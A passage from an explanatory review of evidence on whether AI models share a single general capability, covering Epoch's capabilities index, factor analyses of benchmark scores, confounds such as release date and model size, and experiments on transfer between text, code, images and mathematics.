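C is the model's index, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose index equals the difficulty should score 50%. If s is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 20 points above should score 88%. Epoch estimates C, d and s together from the available scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an index of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Because many models have scores on both old and new benchmarks, the index can be used to compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

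According to Epoch, a highly specialised model may get a low overall index even if it is very capable in its own domain. Epoch therefore also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with 160 overall.

Epoch's index is based on the assumption that there is a single ability, so its existence is not evidence for one. The index's median correlation with the benchmarks is 0.90, partly because Epoch calculates it from them. Its correlation with one of the benchmarks is only 0.46.

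Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* runs PCA on benchmarks created since 2023 to look for further dimensions. The first component accounted for about half the variation and had fairly similar positive weights on its main benchmarks, which range from graduate-level science to fixing software. When Epoch compared each component with those in random data of the same size, only one other component stood out, and its statistical significance was borderline.

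Models scored higher on this weaker component if they did better on tasks that involve operating a computer, and lower if they did better on questions about videos and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which explains the joke in the title. This is weak evidence of a second dimension, but the pattern matches Anthropic's known focus on coding and computer tasks.

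### Models from different years

The choice of models strongly affects these results. In the invented scores, suppose model A is several years older than the others and model E several years newer. Nearly all the agreement between the tests comes from these two models, because A scores low on every test and E scores high. Without them, the correlation between coding and science falls from 0.70 to −0.50, and the first component's share falls from 90% to 50%.

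Epoch warns that its correlations have this problem. Its data for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two models in the same order. By contrast, the Fiction.liveBench benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

Krakauer's study controls for release date most directly. It uses published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 19 models had complete results on the five main tests, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each test's scores over time and kept only each model's distance from that line. The first component's share fell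 to 77%, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

Most of the general factor therefore remained after adjusting for release date. A model that was unusually good at mathematics for its release date was usually also good at programming for that date. However, the sample is small, and a straight-line adjustment may not remove the whole effect of time. It also doesn't account for differences in size and budget between models of the same age.

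### Krakauer's falling general factor

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and analysed each period separately, using four tests and leaving out graduate-level science. The first component's share fell from 92% to 64% as reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, arrived. Krakauer interprets this as a sign that models were becoming more specialised. The last column below gives a rough estimate of the average share that the same number of models would produce if the four tests were unrelated.

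| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component | If tests were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | About 72% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | Just under 50% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | Just under 50% |
| September 2024 – 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | About 60% |

With so few models, chance alone produces a large first component. The figures for the two middle periods are well above that level, which is some evidence of a general factor. The 64% for the last period is close to what unrelated tests would give, but four models are too few to show that the tests had become unrelated, and replacing one could change the result considerably. Krakauer acknowledges that there are too few data to confirm a second factor statistically.

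Even a real drop could have another explanation. As strong models approach the maximum score on older tests, the remaining differences are small and partly random, which weakens the correlations. Krakauer notes that such a test is useless for this kind of analysis.

Combining the periods almost eliminates the fall. Krakauer added models in order of release and repeated the analysis each time. The first component's share stayed above 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. The pooled figure has the opposite weakness, because it includes the differences between old and new models.

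Krakauer also infers specialisation from the correlations that remain after removing the first component. Seven of the ten correlations between the five tests were then negative, and the average was −0.24. Removing the component would produce almost exactly this average without any specialisation. When the tests have nearly equal weights, removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on others. With five tests, the remaining correlations then have to average about −0.25.

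Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school mathematics with programming (0.53), which suggests some narrower abilities beneath the general one. However, when Krakauer analysed the periods separately, the correlation between competition mathematics and science fell from 0.92 among the models of 2023 and early 2024 to 0.13 among those of mid-2024. With only seven or eight models in each period, it is hard to say whether the abilities separated or the samples merely differed.

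### Size as the common cause

Larger models usually score higher on everything, so differences in size alone could produce a general factor. In Burnell's study, all three factors correlated with the logarithm of model size, at 0.49 to 0.70. Kearns (2025) tested this explanation on a far larger sample in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The study covered 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and their scores on 19 kinds of reasoning puzzle from one benchmark.

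The average rank correlation between models' scores on different puzzles was 0.64, ranging from 0.11 to 0.93 for individual pairs. Kearns estimated how each score rises with the number of parameters and removed that effect, which lowered the average correlation to 0.48. So even among models of equal size, those that do better on one puzzle tend to do better on the others.

Another of Kearns's experiments supports this. Using the weaker 80% of models, he related the score on each puzzle type either to parameter count alone or to components of the other 18 scores, then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. For all 19 types, the predictions from parameter count had larger errors. The other scores must contain useful information that parameter count lacks, some of it probably about the amount of training data.

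Kearns goes further and argues that the single general factor is an illusion created by model size. In an ordinary factor analysis of his data, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. In his preferred analysis, which includes size, the largest three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But for that analysis he also converted the scores to a scale that allows for random guessing and for the S-shaped rise in scores. When he made the same conversion without including size, he got almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%.

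The conversion therefore seems to explain the split better than size does. Ordinary factor analysis assumes that each score rises in a straight line with ability. If easy puzzles level off just as hard ones begin to improve, that assumption can distort the number and size of the factors. The number of abilities a study finds may depend as much on such choices of method as on the models.

Kearns's lower correlation, which controls for size, does not rule out a general ability. If adding parameters makes a model better at everything, size may be a cause of general ability rather than an alternative explanation for the scores. The correlation measures how closely scores on different tests track each other among models of the same size, not across all models.

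### Missing scores and similar tests

Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so some analysts estimate the missing scores. For its PCA, Epoch estimated each one from the five most similar models. This assumes that models with similar scores on some tests would have similar scores on the rest, which is part of what the analysis is meant to test. Ruan's group estimated less than 1% of its data, and Kearns dropped the 181 models with incomplete results. Both still found a dominant component, so estimated scores can't fully explain it.

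Excluding models with incomplete results is also a problem because it shrinks the sample and can bias it. Fewer than half of Krakauer's 39 models had scores on all five tests, and developers are more likely to publish results for prominent models and for tests on which their models do well.

Another objection is that the tests are too alike. Kearns's highest correlation, 0.93, was between two puzzle types that both involve recalling the properties of items in a list. Ten tests of reading and reasoning would yield a general factor even if models had many other, unrelated abilities. Epoch partly addresses this by separating the tests into categories, and the correlation between categories remained high. Haznitrama and colleagues interpret their 75% figure as a sign that standard benchmarks overlap.

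They therefore gave ten models adapted versions of three psychological tests: completing a pattern of shapes or symbols, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The models' combined scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks, so the general factor extended to rather different tasks.

The picture version of the pattern test was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09. It might measure an ability that standard benchmarks miss, but the sample was ten models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68.

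Training for known tests is the hardest problem to rule out, and none of these studies rules it out. If a developer prepares a model for twenty popular benchmarks, all twenty scores will rise, even if preparing for each one took separate work. Epoch suggests checking whether an unusual new benchmark follows the general component, but outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure which benchmarks would be unusual for it.

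### A general ability with narrower ones beside it

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) estimates a general ability and several narrower ones at the same time. It uses over 4,000 models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which cover instruction following, mathematics, science, broad knowledge and two kinds of reasoning.

The researchers compared six arrangements of abilities. They preferred one in which each answer depends on a general ability and a narrower ability specific to the question's benchmark. Its error in reproducing the correlations between questions was 0.05, compared with 0.06 for a general ability alone and 0.09 for six unrelated abilities. Some other arrangements had the same error but predicted answers left out of the fit less accurately.

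Hardy and colleagues then estimated how each ability changes with model size, allowing for the type of training and who submitted the model. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general ability by 1.05 on their scale. It raised the ability specific to broad knowledge by 0.52, but changed the other five specific abilities by only −0.08 to 0.13. Most of the apparent benefit of size on any one benchmark therefore came through the general ability.

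The association with training varied across the narrower abilities. One label for models tuned to follow instructions was associated with an increase of 1.82 in the ability specific to instruction following and a decrease of 1.03 in the ability specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, though the second estimate was much less consistent. These associations come from comparing models that differ in many other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of training.

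Of these studies, this one probably controls most thoroughly for size and training method. It supports a general factor but also shows why a single score can be misleading. Only one of the models in the top 1% of the public ranking was still in the top 1% when ranked by estimated general ability, although about 90% remained in the top tenth.

The narrower abilities are less certain. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible arrangements still fitted well, so a good fit does not prove that each benchmark measures a separate ability. They also warn that many entries on the leaderboard are modified copies or mixtures of a few base models. Four thousand such entries provide much less evidence than 4,000 independently trained models would. This caution also applies to Kearns's results, which come from the same leaderboard.

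### Few tests beyond text

Nearly all this evidence comes from language models taking written tests. Epoch's PCA includes a few tests with video or pictures, but these counted against the models that did best on computer tasks. Haznitrama's group also found a large gap between performance on text and on pictures. On the harder box-searching test, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of the same information. People did about equally well either way.

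Researchers can't calculate this kind of correlation for separate speech, image and robotics systems, because it requires scores from the same systems on both tests. A speech recogniser has no score in mathematics. Epoch gives the example of AlphaGo, which could only play Go.

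## Why fields might improve together

Go programs and speech recognisers both improved quickly in the 2010s, although AlphaGo learned nothing that could help a speech recogniser. Cheaper chips and more investment may have helped both, and these inputs now reach nearly every field. Krakauer adds that language models train on much of the same internet text. Fields also share methods. For example, image recognition researchers adopted the transformer from translation. A third possibility is transfer, in which training a model on one kind of task makes it better at another. Finally, developers may work on every field at once.

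One way to tell these explanations apart is to ask what would happen if developers stopped collecting data and training models for just one field.

| Explanation | While developers neglect the field | When they return to it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared inputs | No improvement | A quick gain, because they can afford a larger training run |
| Shared methods | No improvement | A quick gain, because better designs are ready to use |
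| Transfer | Continued improvement | Less to catch up on |
| Deliberate work on every field | No improvement, or some decline | A slow gain, because the skipped work still has to be done |

Only transfer predicts that a neglected field will keep improving. But transfer can't explain why speech recognition and translation both improved sharply in the 2010s, because separate networks did the two tasks. Shared methods are a better explanation, since both fields made these gains after adopting neural networks.

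All four explanations can be true at once. It is also hard now to neglect a field completely. Web text includes some material on almost every field, so a developer who makes no effort to include chemistry still trains on some of it.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI's essay on "Claudiness" contrasts two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes completely different work. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

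Benchmark scores look much the same whether training in one field improves another or developers just spend more on each field. Suppose three developers spend $2 million, $4 million and $8 million, each splitting the money equally between mathematics and writing. Their models score 40, 50 and 60 on both subjects. The correlation between the mathematics and writing scores is 1, but we can't tell from the scores whether the money spent on mathematics also helped writing.

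If the third developer spent all $8 million on mathematics, its model would still score 60 on both subjects in the deep world, but in the contingent world it would score higher in mathematics and do badly at writing. Developers rarely neglect a popular field on purpose, so published scores contain few such cases.

Epoch finds examples of both worlds in the history of AI. AlphaGo fits the contingent world. Early large language models fit the deep world better, because they were trained only to predict web text but beat specialised systems on many language tasks.

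Epoch sees the Claudiness pattern in current models as slight evidence of a contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. This counts against a purely deep world, but a model could have strong general ability and still benefit further from specialised training.

Epoch thinks developers' spending might be stronger evidence. They pay heavily for specialised data and for practice environments that imitate work in particular industries, which they wouldn't need if any training improved everything. But Epoch notes that they might buy these environments even if practice in one carried over very well to other tasks. The spending shows that developers expect the specialised training to be worth the money, but it doesn't show that the training helps only one field.

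GPT-5.2's writing comes closer to a real case of a neglected field. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2's writing quality was "screwed up" by OpenAI* (2026) reports that users found the model's prose harder to read than that of earlier models, particularly GPT-4.5. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. If he is right, gains in those fields did not carry over to writing. But the evidence is limited to user complaints and one executive's explanation, and the technical training may have harmed the model's writing rather than just failed to improve it.

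### From text to computer code

Controlled experiments can measure transfer directly. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asked how much ordinary text helps a model learn Python, a programming language. They trained some transformers only on Python, and others on text first and then on Python. They then calculated how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed, without the text, to reach the same loss:

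D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_T is this additional amount, called the effective data transferred. D_F is the number of Python characters the model was trained on after the text, and N is the number of parameters. When Python was scarce, the fitted constants were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters trained on 300,000 characters of Python, earlier training on text helped as much as roughly 1,000 times that amount of Python would have. The formula gives about 470 times, so it is only a rough guide. With ten times as much Python, it gives about 70 times the larger amount. Transfer therefore helps most when a field has little data.

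The formula also suggests that if developers neglected Python, models would still get better at it through transfer as they grew, but much more slowly than if developers supplied more Python data. Hernandez and colleagues estimate, speculatively by their own account, that a model the size of GPT-3 with almost no Python training would match one trained on 370 million characters of it, less than 2% of their Python collection. Making the model ten times larger would raise the equivalent amount only 2.4-fold. The formula has no term for the amount of text, so it can't predict the effect of adding more text.

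Closely related data helped more. When half of the first-stage data was code in other programming languages, the formula gives about 11 times as much transfer for a model that has seen almost no Python, and nearly 4 times as much for the model that has seen 300,000 characters of it.

Training on text first could make models perform worse when Python was plentiful. Models with 1 million parameters did better without the text once they had more than 100 million characters of Python. The researchers suggest that the earlier training makes a small model less able to adapt, though better training settings might have solved the problem. They tested only one target, Python, and measured loss rather than whether the models' programs worked.

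### Speech, pictures and text in one model

Two kinds of data can help each other in one model, but they can also compete for its limited capacity. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, trained transformers on seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images, code and descriptions of molecules. They ran more than 250 experiments, first with each kind of data alone and then with seven pairs. For a pair, they fitted this formula:

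mixed loss = average of the two separate losses − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the total number of tokens. C is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other, and the last two terms measure how much the two kinds compete. Suppose C is 0.1 and the competition terms add up to 0.3 in a small model and 0.05 in a large one. The small mixed model then has a loss 0.2 above the average loss of two separate models, and the large one has a loss 0.05 below it.

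Using models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, the researchers predicted that speech and text would stop competing at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it did better than separate speech and text models. The prediction went well beyond the model sizes it was based on, but it covered only this pair. Since the model was slightly larger than the predicted threshold, the test doesn't show exactly where competition ended.

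Even within one training run, a model did not always improve on different kinds of data at the same time. A speech-and-text model with 2.7 billion parameters stopped improving on speech for about 15,000 training steps. Larger models had fewer of these pauses, and average results over a whole dataset usually improved smoothly.

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models on images and text. The average loss fell as compute increased, with an exponent of 0.049, almost the same as GPT-3's 0.048 for text alone. Ten times the compute cut the loss by 13% on image captions, 10% on web pages that mix pictures with text, and 9% on plain text. Models with a separate network for images had nearly the same average exponent. These results support the explanation that fields improve together because they share methods, since one design scaled similarly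 on several kinds of data. They don't show that training on pictures helps a model with text. They also provide little evidence about image generation, because the models produced only words.

More recent experiments hold the amount of one kind of data fixed and add another kind, to test whether the added data improves performance on the first. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), every model trained on 50 billion tokens of visual data, with text increasing from zero to 200 billion tokens. Each increase improved the models' answers to questions about images, though part of this gain may come from understanding the questions better. The loss on generating images also fell, even when the model received no text description of what to draw, which is better evidence that text helped with the images themselves. Because adding text also added compute, the experiment doesn't show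 whether text helped more than an equal amount of additional visual data would have.

*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) found that models trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images plus general data, such as text or video, did better than models trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. So a developer who wants a model to do well in one field may get better results by training it partly on data from others.

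Training on pictures helps much less with text. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) kept the text at 250 billion tokens and added up to 75 billion tokens of data that included pictures. Average accuracy on 16 text tests hardly changed for models of any size from 71 million to 3 billion parameters. On a narrower set of written questions, models trained with pictures did better, especially the larger ones. The researchers think these models had learned about spatial and other relations from the pictures. *More Than Seeing* (2026) also found almost no change in average text scores when it removed the visual content, although pictures were associated with better scores in coding and common sense.

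If developers neglected vision, then, their work on text would probably still improve vision somewhat, whereas work on vision would do little for neglected text skills. A correlation between the two fields is the same in either direction, so it can't be used to detect this difference.

Some tasks also need data that combines both media. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, gave small networks pictures and recordings of digits. In one task, the networks had to add a pictured digit to a spoken one and give the last digit of the sum, such as 2 for a pictured 7 and a spoken 5. Neither digit alone gives any clue to the answer.

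More pictures and more recordings did not help with this task unless they came in pairs. Even then, the networks did no better than guessing until they had seen about 2,900 different pairs and had seen them repeated enough times. When all the pairs came at the start of training, the networks learned the task and then forgot it. The networks were small and the tasks simple, but the results show how two fields could both improve without any gain on a task that combines them.

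### From mathematics to other tasks

Different kinds of text can also help or interfere with one another. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) estimated how seven kinds of training data affect scores on tests of programming, school mathematics and following instructions. Mathematics and code data improved scores on all three, and mathematics data had a larger estimated effect on programming than code did. Books had the most negative effect on all three.

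Mathematics is useful for studying whether gains in one field carry over to others, because models have improved at it quickly. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 public models that had received extra training in reasoning. Most of the models that succeeded at mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other fields. Gains carried over more often in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained to imitate worked solutions, but the models also differed in size and data, which may explain some of the difference.

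The researchers therefore trained the model Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised training, it imitated correct solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward for right answers. The table gives average accuracy on four tests of each kind.

| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks with little reasoning |
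|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Supervised training | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

Supervised training and reinforcement learning improved mathematics scores by similar amounts, but supervised training more than halved the average score on tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation. It also lowered the programming score from 29.7% to 21.9%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 40.6%.

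The averages for other reasoning depend heavily on one planning test, where scores rose from 10.7% to over 65% with either method. Without that test, the average gain is less than 1 point for supervised training and nearly 10 points for reinforcement learning. Such a large jump after training only on mathematics may mean that the model learned to give answers in the expected form rather than became much better at planning.

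Huan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning does less damage than supervised training because it changes the model less. The model learns from solutions it was already fairly likely to write. Reinforcement learning on mathematics mainly changed the probabilities of words that connect steps, such as "but" and "so", while supervised training also changed the probabilities of many words unrelated to the task.

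Later work has weakened the contrast between the two methods. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that supervised training on long solutions first lowers scores in other fields, then raises them if training continues, so testing too early would make the loss look permanent. The gains also depended on good training solutions and a capable starting model. Even then, the models became less safe as their reasoning improved.

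The amount and variety of data also matter. In reinforcement learning, a model tries each problem many times and sees many different solutions, while supervised training often uses fewer solutions. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) gave supervised training as many solutions as reinforcement learning had used, and the two methods then did about equally well outside the training field. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) also found that supervised training could match or beat reinforcement learning with suitable data. Supervised training therefore does not always cause a large drop like the one in Huan's experiment.

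It is less clear how much of the gain is new ability. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which 10 examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning. Such examples could hardly teach mathematics, so they probably taught the model to use what it already knew. The survey also cites evidence of new ability, including models that combined simple skills to solve unfamiliar problems.

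*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) similarly concludes that reinforcement learning can bring out existing knowledge in mathematics, code and science, which pretraining covers well, but is more likely to build new reasoning skills in fields that pretraining covers poorly. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training on any of four fields raised a small model's mathematics score by about 20 percentage points, but logic and puzzle scores hardly improved without training on logic or puzzles. So some apparent transfer to mathematics may depend on developers having already included plenty of mathematics in the pretraining data.

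### Writing stories in Maasai

Writing short stories in Maasai is a hard case for all four explanations, because there is little Maasai text to train a language model on and no program can check whether a story is good. Cheaper compute would help only a little without more text. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the shared method behind many recent gains in reasoning, can't be applied directly. If transfer is strong, the stories should improve anyway as models get better at other languages and other kinds of writing. If improvement depends on deliberate work, the stories will stay poor until a developer pays Maasai speakers to write and judge them.

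Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on fields without an automatic check in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts at a time, changing only the kind of prompt and the kind of reward. In mathematics, an answer checker rewarded right answers. A reward model, a network trained on people's preferences between answers, could score any response. For the two conversation tests in the table, an AI judge compared the trained model's answers with another model's, and the score is the share of comparisons the trained model won.

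| Training prompts | Reward | Mathematics | Programming | AlpacaEval (conversation) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Answer checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

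Training on mathematics with an answer checker raised AlpacaEval scores 45% as much as chat training did, and Arena-Hard scores 71% as much, so transfer to a field without checkable answers was substantial but incomplete. Training on 46 times as many checkable questions did not close the gap, and the resulting model scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval. Scores rose well above that only with a reward model, and they rose most with open-ended prompts. Even without any chat prompts, training with the reward model on a broad range of web questions raised the AlpacaEval score to 47.8%. This fits the deliberate-work explanation, because a reward model takes separate work to build.

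Chat training improved mathematics and programming almost as much as mathematics training did. Developers could therefore have neglected both fields at this stage and gotten nearly the same scores. But the starting model had already learned a lot about both in pretraining, so this doesn't show that developers could have neglected them from the beginning.

English conversation is also an easier case than Maasai stories, because the reward model had learned from a large collection of human preferences. The very low scores for Maasai in the 2025 translation contest may partly reflect faulty ratings, but they provide no evidence that transfer had solved the problem. Hernandez's formula suggests that even a small amount of new Maasai text would be unusually valuable, because transfer multiplies scarce data the most. A developer would still need a way to judge the stories, and Yin and colleagues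 did not test whether a reward model trained on English preferences would work in another language.
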